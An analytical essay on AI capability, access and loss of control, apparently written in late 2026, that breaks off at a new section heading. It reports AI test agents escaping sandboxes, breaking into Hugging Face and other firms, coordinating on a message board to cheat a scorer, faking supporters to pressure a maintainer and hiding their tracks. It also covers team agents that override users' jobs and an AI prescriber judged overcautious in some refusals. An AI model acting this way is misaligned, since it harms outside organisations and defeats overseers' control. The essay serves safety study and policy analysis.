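In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Research & Development World*. With a setup adapted to the model, it scored 99.9%. An earlier model had reached around 30%, according to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents. GPT-6 Astra therefore gained about 33 points over that model on the standard setup, and adapting the setup added another 37.

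MindStudio attributes the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores to whether the software preserves the model's reasoning between turns and how it shortens a long history. That is plausible for games in which players have to remember what they have tried. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model choosing which strategy notes to carry forward and inventing a compact notation for objects, rules and unfinished plans. If the software discarded this work, the model would have to start again.

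Strands Agents reports an even larger gap for Anthropic's Opus 5, between 30.16% in the published results and 99.95% with Strands Agents' software. It was testing its own product, and the comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games.

If capability means what a model can do under good conditions, the higher score is the better estimate of it. The standard setup is still the right choice for comparing models, since it gives none of them a custom-made advantage. A risk assessor should care more about the higher score, because anyone with access to the model might build a better setup after its release. A low score on a standard test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

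### One model in a team

A model's surroundings can also include other copies of the same model. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual definition of empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. Two experiments from late 2026 instead measured the results of such arrangements.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety and cost conflict. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases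 while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could meet both targets, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to $1,445 even if everyone else was discharged.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. The researchers tested both setups on five Anthropic models and ran most combinations about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

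Teams of more capable models are not less safe on every task. When the agents built a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted either result by testing only single agents, and testing teams on the recommender would have misled it badly about the sepsis task.

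Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers who each owned one module were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage across models fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the recommender.

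Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most dependable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification. However, the single agent is a debatable standard for judging the teams, because the two goals conflicted. A team that caught fewer cases also spent less, so part of the gap between the team and the single agent comes from a different choice between lives and money. The gap matters in a hospital, but it reflects propensity as much as ability.

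Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce, and compared one coordinator serving everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that a poor result would reflect the arrangement. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could talk to one another:

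| What the users share | One coordinator | A separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget (value of work completed, as a share of the best possible) | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a release (same measure) | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with each patient's details spread over several calls (urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 85% | 70% |

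In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. The team failed because the agent placing the order often did so before the request had entered its working context, even though the request had nearly always been delivered to it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

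More access did not always give agents more influence. Across the clinic scenarios that both kinds of team attempted, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without direct messaging and 70% of the time when they could message one another. Stricter booking instructions raised the messaging team's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. These results suggest that a team's arrangement and instructions can matter at least as much as a moderate difference between models, although a different change helped in each setting.

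### What each kind of assessment would miss

Task tests are useful because a developer can run the same ones on every version of a model and compare the results. The developer can also run them before release, when it can still hold the model back. That may be the best time to test a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer will never see most of its deployments. An analysis of permissions also can't reveal that a new model has learned to design a pathogen, an ability that could do great harm even if the model can only chat with users.

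Task tests would miss the Cloudflare and Stripe service because it didn't change any model. They would also miss a program like Knight's, because nobody would have thought it worth testing for dangerous capabilities, and the sepsis team, because its members were all copies of a model that did much better alone.

An assessment of the surroundings could catch all three, and an organisation can start one without waiting for researchers to agree on thresholds. But it needs some estimate of skill, or it will treat a random program and an expert as equally dangerous. It can also miss harm to some people if it measures only a total. In the contest over the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An assessor who looked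 only at the group's output would have counted the interference as an improvement, despite the harm to the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

The obvious remedy is to run task tests in a copy of the intended deployment, with the same tools, memory, permissions and number of agents. The computation required limits how often anyone can do this. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with a team of Opus 5 agents took about 3.4 billion tokens. An organisation would have to use the less resource-intensive analysis of access to choose which arrangements to test fully, and repeat those tests when it changes the model or the setup.

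Even a careful copy of an environment covers only the access its builders knew about. On one set of tasks from the WebArena benchmark, Song and colleagues found that the language model Qwen performed poorly but had high effective empowerment. The tasks were meant to take place on a simulated version of Reddit, but in 40% of its runs Qwen went to outside websites, including the real Reddit.

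## Whether a system can gain access it was not meant to have

A test agent that accidentally reaches the real Reddit mostly spoils the researchers' data. But in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations over the internet. Meta reported similar behaviour in its own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The European Commission may soon investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

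When Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the important limits lie outside the system, they assume that those limits hold. If a system can widen its own access, a more capable model may become more powerful without anyone granting it more access.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them in sandboxes, sealed-off virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software from an internal store that could fetch packages from outside. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do.

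The agents found previously unknown flaws in the store, got onto the internet through it, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal, though not Modal's own platform. At other companies, they used accounts whose passwords were already public. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

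According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, took keys to internal services and copied some private data to public pages. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached a released product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion within days, so the outcome was far milder than the scenarios Stix and colleagues call loss of control.

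OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents’ activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

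OpenAI explained the cause more fully in August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). No model had ever solved 198 particular tasks out of the test's 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its training had sometimes rewarded attempts to get around the limits of its environment.

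Much of the hacking, which went on for days, did not raise the agents' scores. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is some evidence against malice, but Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system seek access because it is useful. OpenAI found that some agents did this when they stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. Others read the message board, described the activity as unethical and refused to take part.

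### Anthropic's agents and three organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the agents' task was to find information hidden on a made-up network. Anthropic intended them to have no internet access and told them they had none, but the machines had an open connection because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests.

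The six runs affected three organisations:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took passwords and keys, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic considers this the most serious case.
- In one run, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that Python programmers use. The software stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent then used to get further into its systems.
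- In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The agents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. When Anthropic contacted the organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This explains well how the agents got onto the internet, but it explains less well what they did there, because the three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then went back to treating everything as a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The research model concluded that its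 target was real and stopped, but it had already broken in.

The research model was the newest of the three, which might mean that more advanced models show better judgement. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the three models faced different situations and nobody designed the runs as a comparison.

The Mythos 5 run also contains a small example of an external limit. To publish the software, the agent needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number and failed each time, then found a way to do without one. The payment systems blocked its attempts to get money, but the agent still succeeded because another route had no such check.

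### The UK institute's tests

Unlike in both companies' tests, the agents in the UK tests had internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), in which AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. AISI switched off the developers' filters and allowed open internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

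In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. It attributes two of them to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Mythos 5, which gives the following breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
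| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people who vouched for the code and pressured the project's volunteer maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

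AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a badly written prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had been unclear that models with safety training needed this instruction. It also hadn't built real-time monitoring for the runs. While doing general monitoring, its security team noticed unusual traffic, then shut everything down within about an hour.

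Anthropic said it would investigate with AISI, and OpenAI promised to help improve shared practices for risky tests, as Stanciuc reported in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026).

### Faulty environments or capable models

One can read all this as mistakes by the people running the tests. Anthropic left a connection open by accident, and AISI did so deliberately. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. Given that and the lack of filters, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising".

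OpenAI also missed chances to prevent its incident. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI already used software elsewhere to monitor models' written reasoning, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

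After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack computers outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products. The model was the same, so its surroundings had changed its propensity to attack, much as in *The Missing Boundary* experiment.

On this reading, the remedy is better environments, with more restricted networks, live monitoring, solvable tasks and clear rules about what is off limits. All three organisations have promised similar changes.

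The other reading is that a model's capability determines how much harm a mistake can do. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and blocked direct access to the internet. The flaws that let the agents out would not have helped a model too weak to find them. AISI similarly admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk in its own tests of earlier models, and that it did not reconsider quickly enough as improving models made the same access more dangerous.

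This reading fits OpenAI's case much better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's agents created a connection, while Anthropic's used one that people had left open. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the OpenAI agents' reachable capability was far greater than their contextual capability, and OpenAI had designed its test around their contextual capability. The agents were still much clumsier than the intelligence service in the AI Futures Project's comparison, since they crashed the software store through heavy use and their attempts to fake their own records were easy to spot.

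But a mistake can still cause harm when the system is weaker, as Knight Capital's losses show. Capability matters most when harm depends on the system finding and exploiting the mistake. If people have already given a program control over something valuable, a very simple fault may be enough to cause harm.

The two explanations of what happened in July can both be true, but they lead to different expectations about the future. Someone who blames the environments should expect good engineering to contain agents even as models improve, while someone who stresses capability should expect an environment that contains this year's models to fail against later ones unless its defences also improve.

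### Evidence that would separate the readings

OpenAI accidentally ran a rough test of this. The agents' activity knocked out the software store on 4 July, and OpenAI staff then closed the routes they knew about, removed a shared password and rebuilt the store. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

That counts against the idea that fixing known faults is enough. But it isn't a fair test of the best that engineers can do, because the people in charge of the repair did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating and escaping. OpenAI made much more drastic changes after 20 July, removing the store from these test environments and at first blocking all outgoing connections. If more capable models stay inside environments like that for several years, the case for better engineering will look much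 stronger.

AISI's results come closest to comparing models with the same access. About one Mythos 5 run in five involved unsanctioned action, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs by other models. Internet access alone evidently wasn't enough to produce the behaviour. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents reused. The gap between models could also reflect propensity as much as capability.

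OpenAI's incident has the same problem. Greenblatt reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, although OpenAI describes the main model as similar in scale to Sol. The main model's training for persistence and teamwork may explain much of the difference, but so might the number of runs each model made.

OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. More reasoning makes a model more capable in practice, so this supports the second reading somewhat. Longer reasoning also gives the model more time to get stuck and start looking for other ways to succeed.

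A proper experiment would put models of different ability into the same flawed environment, with a simulated internet in place of the real one so that no outsider could get hurt. In some versions the connection would be open, and in others a model would need skill to find it. The researchers would also vary whether the task was solvable and whether the instructions said what was off limits. They would then ask each model, in separate runs, to exploit the flaw, to test whether it could. A model that succeeds when asked but stays inside the environment during ordinary runs has the capability but not the propensity.

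The first reading would be more likely if clear instructions and closed connections kept every model inside, and the second if stronger models kept finding ways out that weaker ones could not find even when asked. The researchers would also need to record how much each escaped agent reached, because a strong model might escape no more often than a weak one but do far more damage when it did.

They should test agents in groups as well as individually. If OpenAI's hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would still have joined. That would be a huge improvement if each agent worked alone, but in July a single agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours. A low rate per agent is therefore much less reassuring when agents can share what they find.

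### Access through people

A system that can't get past a technical limit may be able to persuade someone to lift it. The agent in AISI's test had no permission to change the project itself, so it invented supporters for its malicious code to try to win the maintainer's approval. It also messaged other people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

These attempts failed, but only narrowly in some cases. AISI says the outcome depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment to examine it. This still gave the agent brief access to that environment, according to the extracts from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces.

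OpenAI's agents discussed a politer version of the same approach. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and it asked the others to approve or veto the plan because it might count as manipulation. Another objected. But requiring approval is only useful if the system can tell who is entitled to give it. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent then posted a "go" message with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it.

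A system can also gain access through people without deceiving them. A model in a chat window has no access to a hospital's budget, but its advice affects the budget if the finance director follows it. The director may later connect the model to the accounts because the advice has been good. Because the director would be granting this access deliberately, a security team looking for break-ins would find nothing wrong.

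Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this could end badly on a much larger scale, with people transferring important decisions to AI, gradually losing meaningful influence over them, and eventually having no realistic way to regain it. They stress that delegation alone doesn't cause this, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

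The 2026 incidents provide little evidence about this slower route. In them, agents tried to trick strangers over a few days, which takes a different skill from giving useful advice for years. The incidents do show that an agent may try to gain access through people when it can't do so by technical means, even though nobody has told it to. An organisation that relies on human approval should therefore treat the people who approve requests as part of the system it has to protect.

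### Models that staff find hard to contain

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, by November 2026, some employees of the two companies doubted their strongest models could ever be safe to release. Both companies had internal models far more capable than their public ones. According to Faisal's summary of the Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (2026), the sources said that some of these models were difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even in internal tests.

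Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Some thought the problem was fixable. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. According to Mills, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

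The sources know these models better than outsiders do, and their number makes the report hard to dismiss. But "hard to contain" could mean that a model escaped from a carefully secured environment or that it found an obvious hole in a poorly secured one. The first would be much stronger evidence that a capable model can gain access it was not meant to have. Without details of the tests, the report is better evidence that staff are worried than that no environment could contain the models.

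Anthropic's point about internal use is easier to check against the events of July. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the hacking, and only a small number of its staff used it, but it still reached Hugging Face. An internal model may also be close to especially valuable targets, including the computers on which the company trains and tests its other models.

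## Whether people will limit the power they hand over

Most AI agents don't need to break into anything because people have already given them the access they need. In Carlsmith's example, a contractor named Bob doesn't need to hack the company's bank account if his client gives him the password. So even if every technical limit held, AI systems could still end up with too much power because people had granted it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to limit the power they hand over where mistakes would have serious consequences, while Stix and colleagues expect competition to weaken that restraint.

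### A permit to treat acne

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, which the company believes no US state regulator had allowed before. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), an adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

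A model that can choose between acne creams can probably name the standard acne pills too, but Utah doesn't let this one prescribe them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may order only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules block the case or send it to a person if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. Human oversight then loosens in three stages:

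| Stage | Patients | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. In as little as twelve weeks, the share of the AI's prescriptions that are checked could fall from all of them to about one in ten, even if the AI got no better at dermatology.

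The safety targets are weaker evidence than they sound. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). If none of 500 does, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That is probably good enough for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would be far from good enough for heart drugs.

Utah has also specified who can take power back, which the safety engineering study of loss of control found missing from published frameworks. A severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review, and the office can end the pilot at any time for any reason. Under the office's 12-month contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company may use the waiver only for activities in its approved proposal.

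An older pilot shows how such limits work under pressure. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the programme only after it went live, and urged the state to suspend it immediately. State officials declined because a physician was still approving every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

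The state has since tightened the terms. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to move to lighter review, but it now needs 250 in each group of medications. The office also removed two drugs from the list. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

In Doctronic's early results, the first physician to review each case agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When that physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Doctronic would reach the 95% target that Nolla has to meet only if the regulator counted the second reviews. These could only raise the score, since nobody sought one when the first physician had approved.

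### Autonomy as a design choice

Nolla's stages change how much the AI does without a person, which researchers call its autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its surroundings. It illustrates this with an agent that has to write a report on how Americans use generative AI. The model, tools and request stay the same throughout, and only the user's role changes:

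- An operator (level 1) plans and does the work, and the agent helps when asked, perhaps by summarising a paper.
- A collaborator (level 2) shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- A consultant (level 3) gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does the work.
- An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature for something consequential.
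- An observer (level 5) can read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Autonomy in this sense also differs from access. An agent that runs a calculator all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy and hardly any access, while an agent that asks before using each of its dozens of tools has little autonomy despite its broad access.

If the physicians count as the user, Nolla's AI starts at about level 4 and ends close to level 5. Even when the pilot is strictest, the AI does the assessment and people only approve the result. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle similarly told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were in the loop for the renewals, "but the AI is still doing all the work".

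Requiring human approval can give people little control. Besides the rubber-stamping that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about, the paper warns that a misaligned agent might gradually get inattentive approvers used to riskier requests. It adds that an agent that can earn money once someone clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that can earn it without approval. Nolla's second physician helps, but less than one might hope. If each physician misses one bad prescription in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if both have come to trust the AI for the same reasons, they may miss nearly the same ones.

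The paper proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A new tool would invalidate the certificate. An evaluator would find an agent's level by first having it work alone, then giving it more and more help until it passed.

This test undermines the separation between autonomy and capability. An agent that can't finish a task alone gets the same level whether its developer made it wait for approval or it wasn't good enough to finish. If the developer then installs a better model, an agent that has to wait will still wait, but one that used to get stuck may now continue by itself, although nobody decided to give it more autonomy. Autonomy is therefore a design choice only where something, such as an approval requirement, enforces it.

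### Reasons to expect restraint

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly through work where mistakes have serious consequences. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime or neglect a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind modern chatbots.

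One reason for caution is that tests can badly overstate how well a complicated model works. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The tool had partly learned to spot patients whose doctors had already diagnosed sepsis, and that information isn't available when a hospital needs a warning.

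The story is a good argument for restraint, though the hospitals showed only some restraint themselves. They were already using the tool when its faults came to light, but they had limited its power. It sent alerts to physicians, who could ignore them, so its errors were less dangerous than if the same software could have ordered treatment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect regulators to restrain companies that won't restrain themselves. After the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules included circuit breakers, though these didn't prevent Knight Capital's losses two years later. Companies in meatpacking, mining and aviation once competed by cutting corners on safety, and they stopped when regulation made them bear the cost.

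Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as the most careful of four leading companies, also became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the safety records helped cause these results, which is plausible, although four companies are a small sample.

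They offer social media as a counterexample. When a car hits someone, people can usually tell whose car it was. When a teenager becomes unhappy, it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused it, so the company pays little for the harm and regulators are slow to act. Utah has made responsibility for AI prescribing easy to trace, as it is with cars. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the company must insure itself against malpractice by the AI. An email assistant that made millions of people slightly more anxious would be much more like social media, and I would expect far less restraint there.

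### Reasons to expect people to grant too much

People can also give AI influence without asking their institution. In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project cited a survey in which 76% of doctors reported using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Like the company whose finance director follows a chatbot's advice, the hospital may have given ChatGPT no access at all. This kind of use isn't limited by a list of permitted drugs or checked by a second physician.

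Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on adoption are now mostly out of date. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By 2026, some hospitals were promoting the technology. In beSpacific's *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals*, a pathologist describes losing count of the generative AI products that administrators have rolled out. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, has approved none of them for medical use.

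*The deployment has already happened*, a newsletter for intensive care staff, reports that CommonSpirit Health runs about 250 AI tools across more than 150 hospitals, Kaiser Permanente uses AI to write up medical notes in 40 hospitals, and Providence, another hospital group, launched twelve tools in April 2026 alone. These figures are good evidence that large hospital groups no longer wait decades to adopt AI, but they show little about how much power hospitals have handed over, because software that drafts notes and software that can order drugs each count as one tool. Measuring that power would require knowing what each tool may change and who has to approve it.

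Institutions that approve one use of AI tend to be asked to approve more. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, warns that one approval often leads "pretty quickly" to a much larger AI presence than anyone planned. Utah has already authorised other companies to renew prescriptions, and Doctronic hopes to add more drugs. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the staged design because physicians go from checking continuously to checking occasionally.

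Pressure to loosen an AI's limits can come from evidence that they are too strict, as well as from greed or carelessness. Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of prescriptions, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious, which is about 9% of all requests. Some of those patients may have gone without medicine they needed. The company says it can "tune the system" to approve more. Each such adjustment could be sensible, yet together they could give an AI far more authority than the state would have agreed to at the start.

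How careful people are on average may not matter much when an agent can cause harm far beyond its owner, because the least careful owner then largely determines everyone's risk. Bold users also put pressure on others to follow them. For example, a hospital whose rival has cut waiting times with AI has to explain to its patients why it hasn't done the same.

### The argument that society will become vulnerable

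Stix and colleagues think these pressures will eventually produce a "state of vulnerability". Their argument in the *Playbook* runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems keep becoming more capable.
2. Companies and governments have more and more to gain from using them in complex, high-stakes work, so they give them broader access and permissions.
3. Eventually some systems have, or could get for themselves, everything they need to cause a loss of control.
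4. Something sets this off. It could be misalignment, or an ordinary malfunction in a system whose goals are fine.

Stix and colleagues conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They don't think solving alignment would be enough, because nobody can guarantee that a complicated system will never malfunction.

The claims about capability and incentives are hard to dispute. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* also warns that competition can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk. Malfunctions are very likely too. Knight Capital, for example, suffered large losses when its trading software malfunctioned.

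The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that broader access will become enough access to make society vulnerable. An incentive to hand over more power doesn't show how much people will hand over. Utah's regulators, for example, could have sped up the Doctronic pilot but slowed it down. Total access can also grow while each system stays narrowly limited, as it would if ten thousand acne apps were released and none of them could seize a power grid. And nobody knows how much access is enough, so it would be hard to tell whether society had already reached the state of vulnerability.

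How weak this step is depends on the outcome. Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "bounded" if people can still contain it and "strict" if it ends in human extinction. Knight's program, with almost no intelligence, lost a third of the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues set as their threshold, although Knight's staff could switch it off. A more capable agent could plausibly do several times the damage and be harder to stop. The gap between ordinary commercial access and the access an agent would need is vastly larger for extinction, and competition between companies does much less to close it.

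The step is stronger in one respect than it first looks, because a system doesn't have to be given all the access it needs if it "could independently acquire" the rest. OpenAI's agents acquired some access themselves in July, when they used a software store to reach the internet. People who grant access cautiously may therefore still grant enough for a capable agent to begin acquiring more.

The claim that society will "eventually" lose control also depends on how quickly protection improves. Suppose that, once society is vulnerable, the chance of a trigger is 1% every year. Over a century, the chance of at least one is then about 63%. But if better protection halves the yearly chance each year, the total never rises above about 2%, however long one waits. So the conclusion holds only if protection improves too slowly, which Stix and colleagues make plausible but don't establish. They advise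 holding the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension", with emergency plans, testing before deployment and constant monitoring. If that can work, loss of control isn't inevitable, though somebody would have to keep it working indefinitely.

### War

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, so their reasons for expecting restraint may not apply to armies. The AI Futures Project counted military contracts as evidence of fast adoption. Contracts show that armies want the technology, but officers may still limit what they let it decide.

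Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider wars other than those between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars. There were 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. The paper offers three hypotheses about how such wars could make loss of control more likely or more harmful:

- Commanders short of time and resources may deploy systems before anyone has made them safe.
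- A government that has lost many of its officials may use AI in their place, which would give the AI more information and authority.
- People may find it harder to notice that a system is going wrong, work out whose system it is, and intervene.

Kempkey and colleagues call these three hypotheses the most speculative part of their paper and decline to put numbers on them. All three assume that the warring parties can get systems capable enough to be dangerous. Some factors also weigh against them, since commanders generally want weapons that behave predictably, and AI might help officials do their jobs instead of replacing them.

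The hypothesis about weakened governments seems the most convincing to me, at least for long wars. Utah can limit its acne app because it has a functioning regulator, physicians with time to review cases, and courts where patients can sue. A state at war may lose all of these, and the same shortage of trained people that weakened its oversight would make it want to rely on AI.

### AI companies that use their own models

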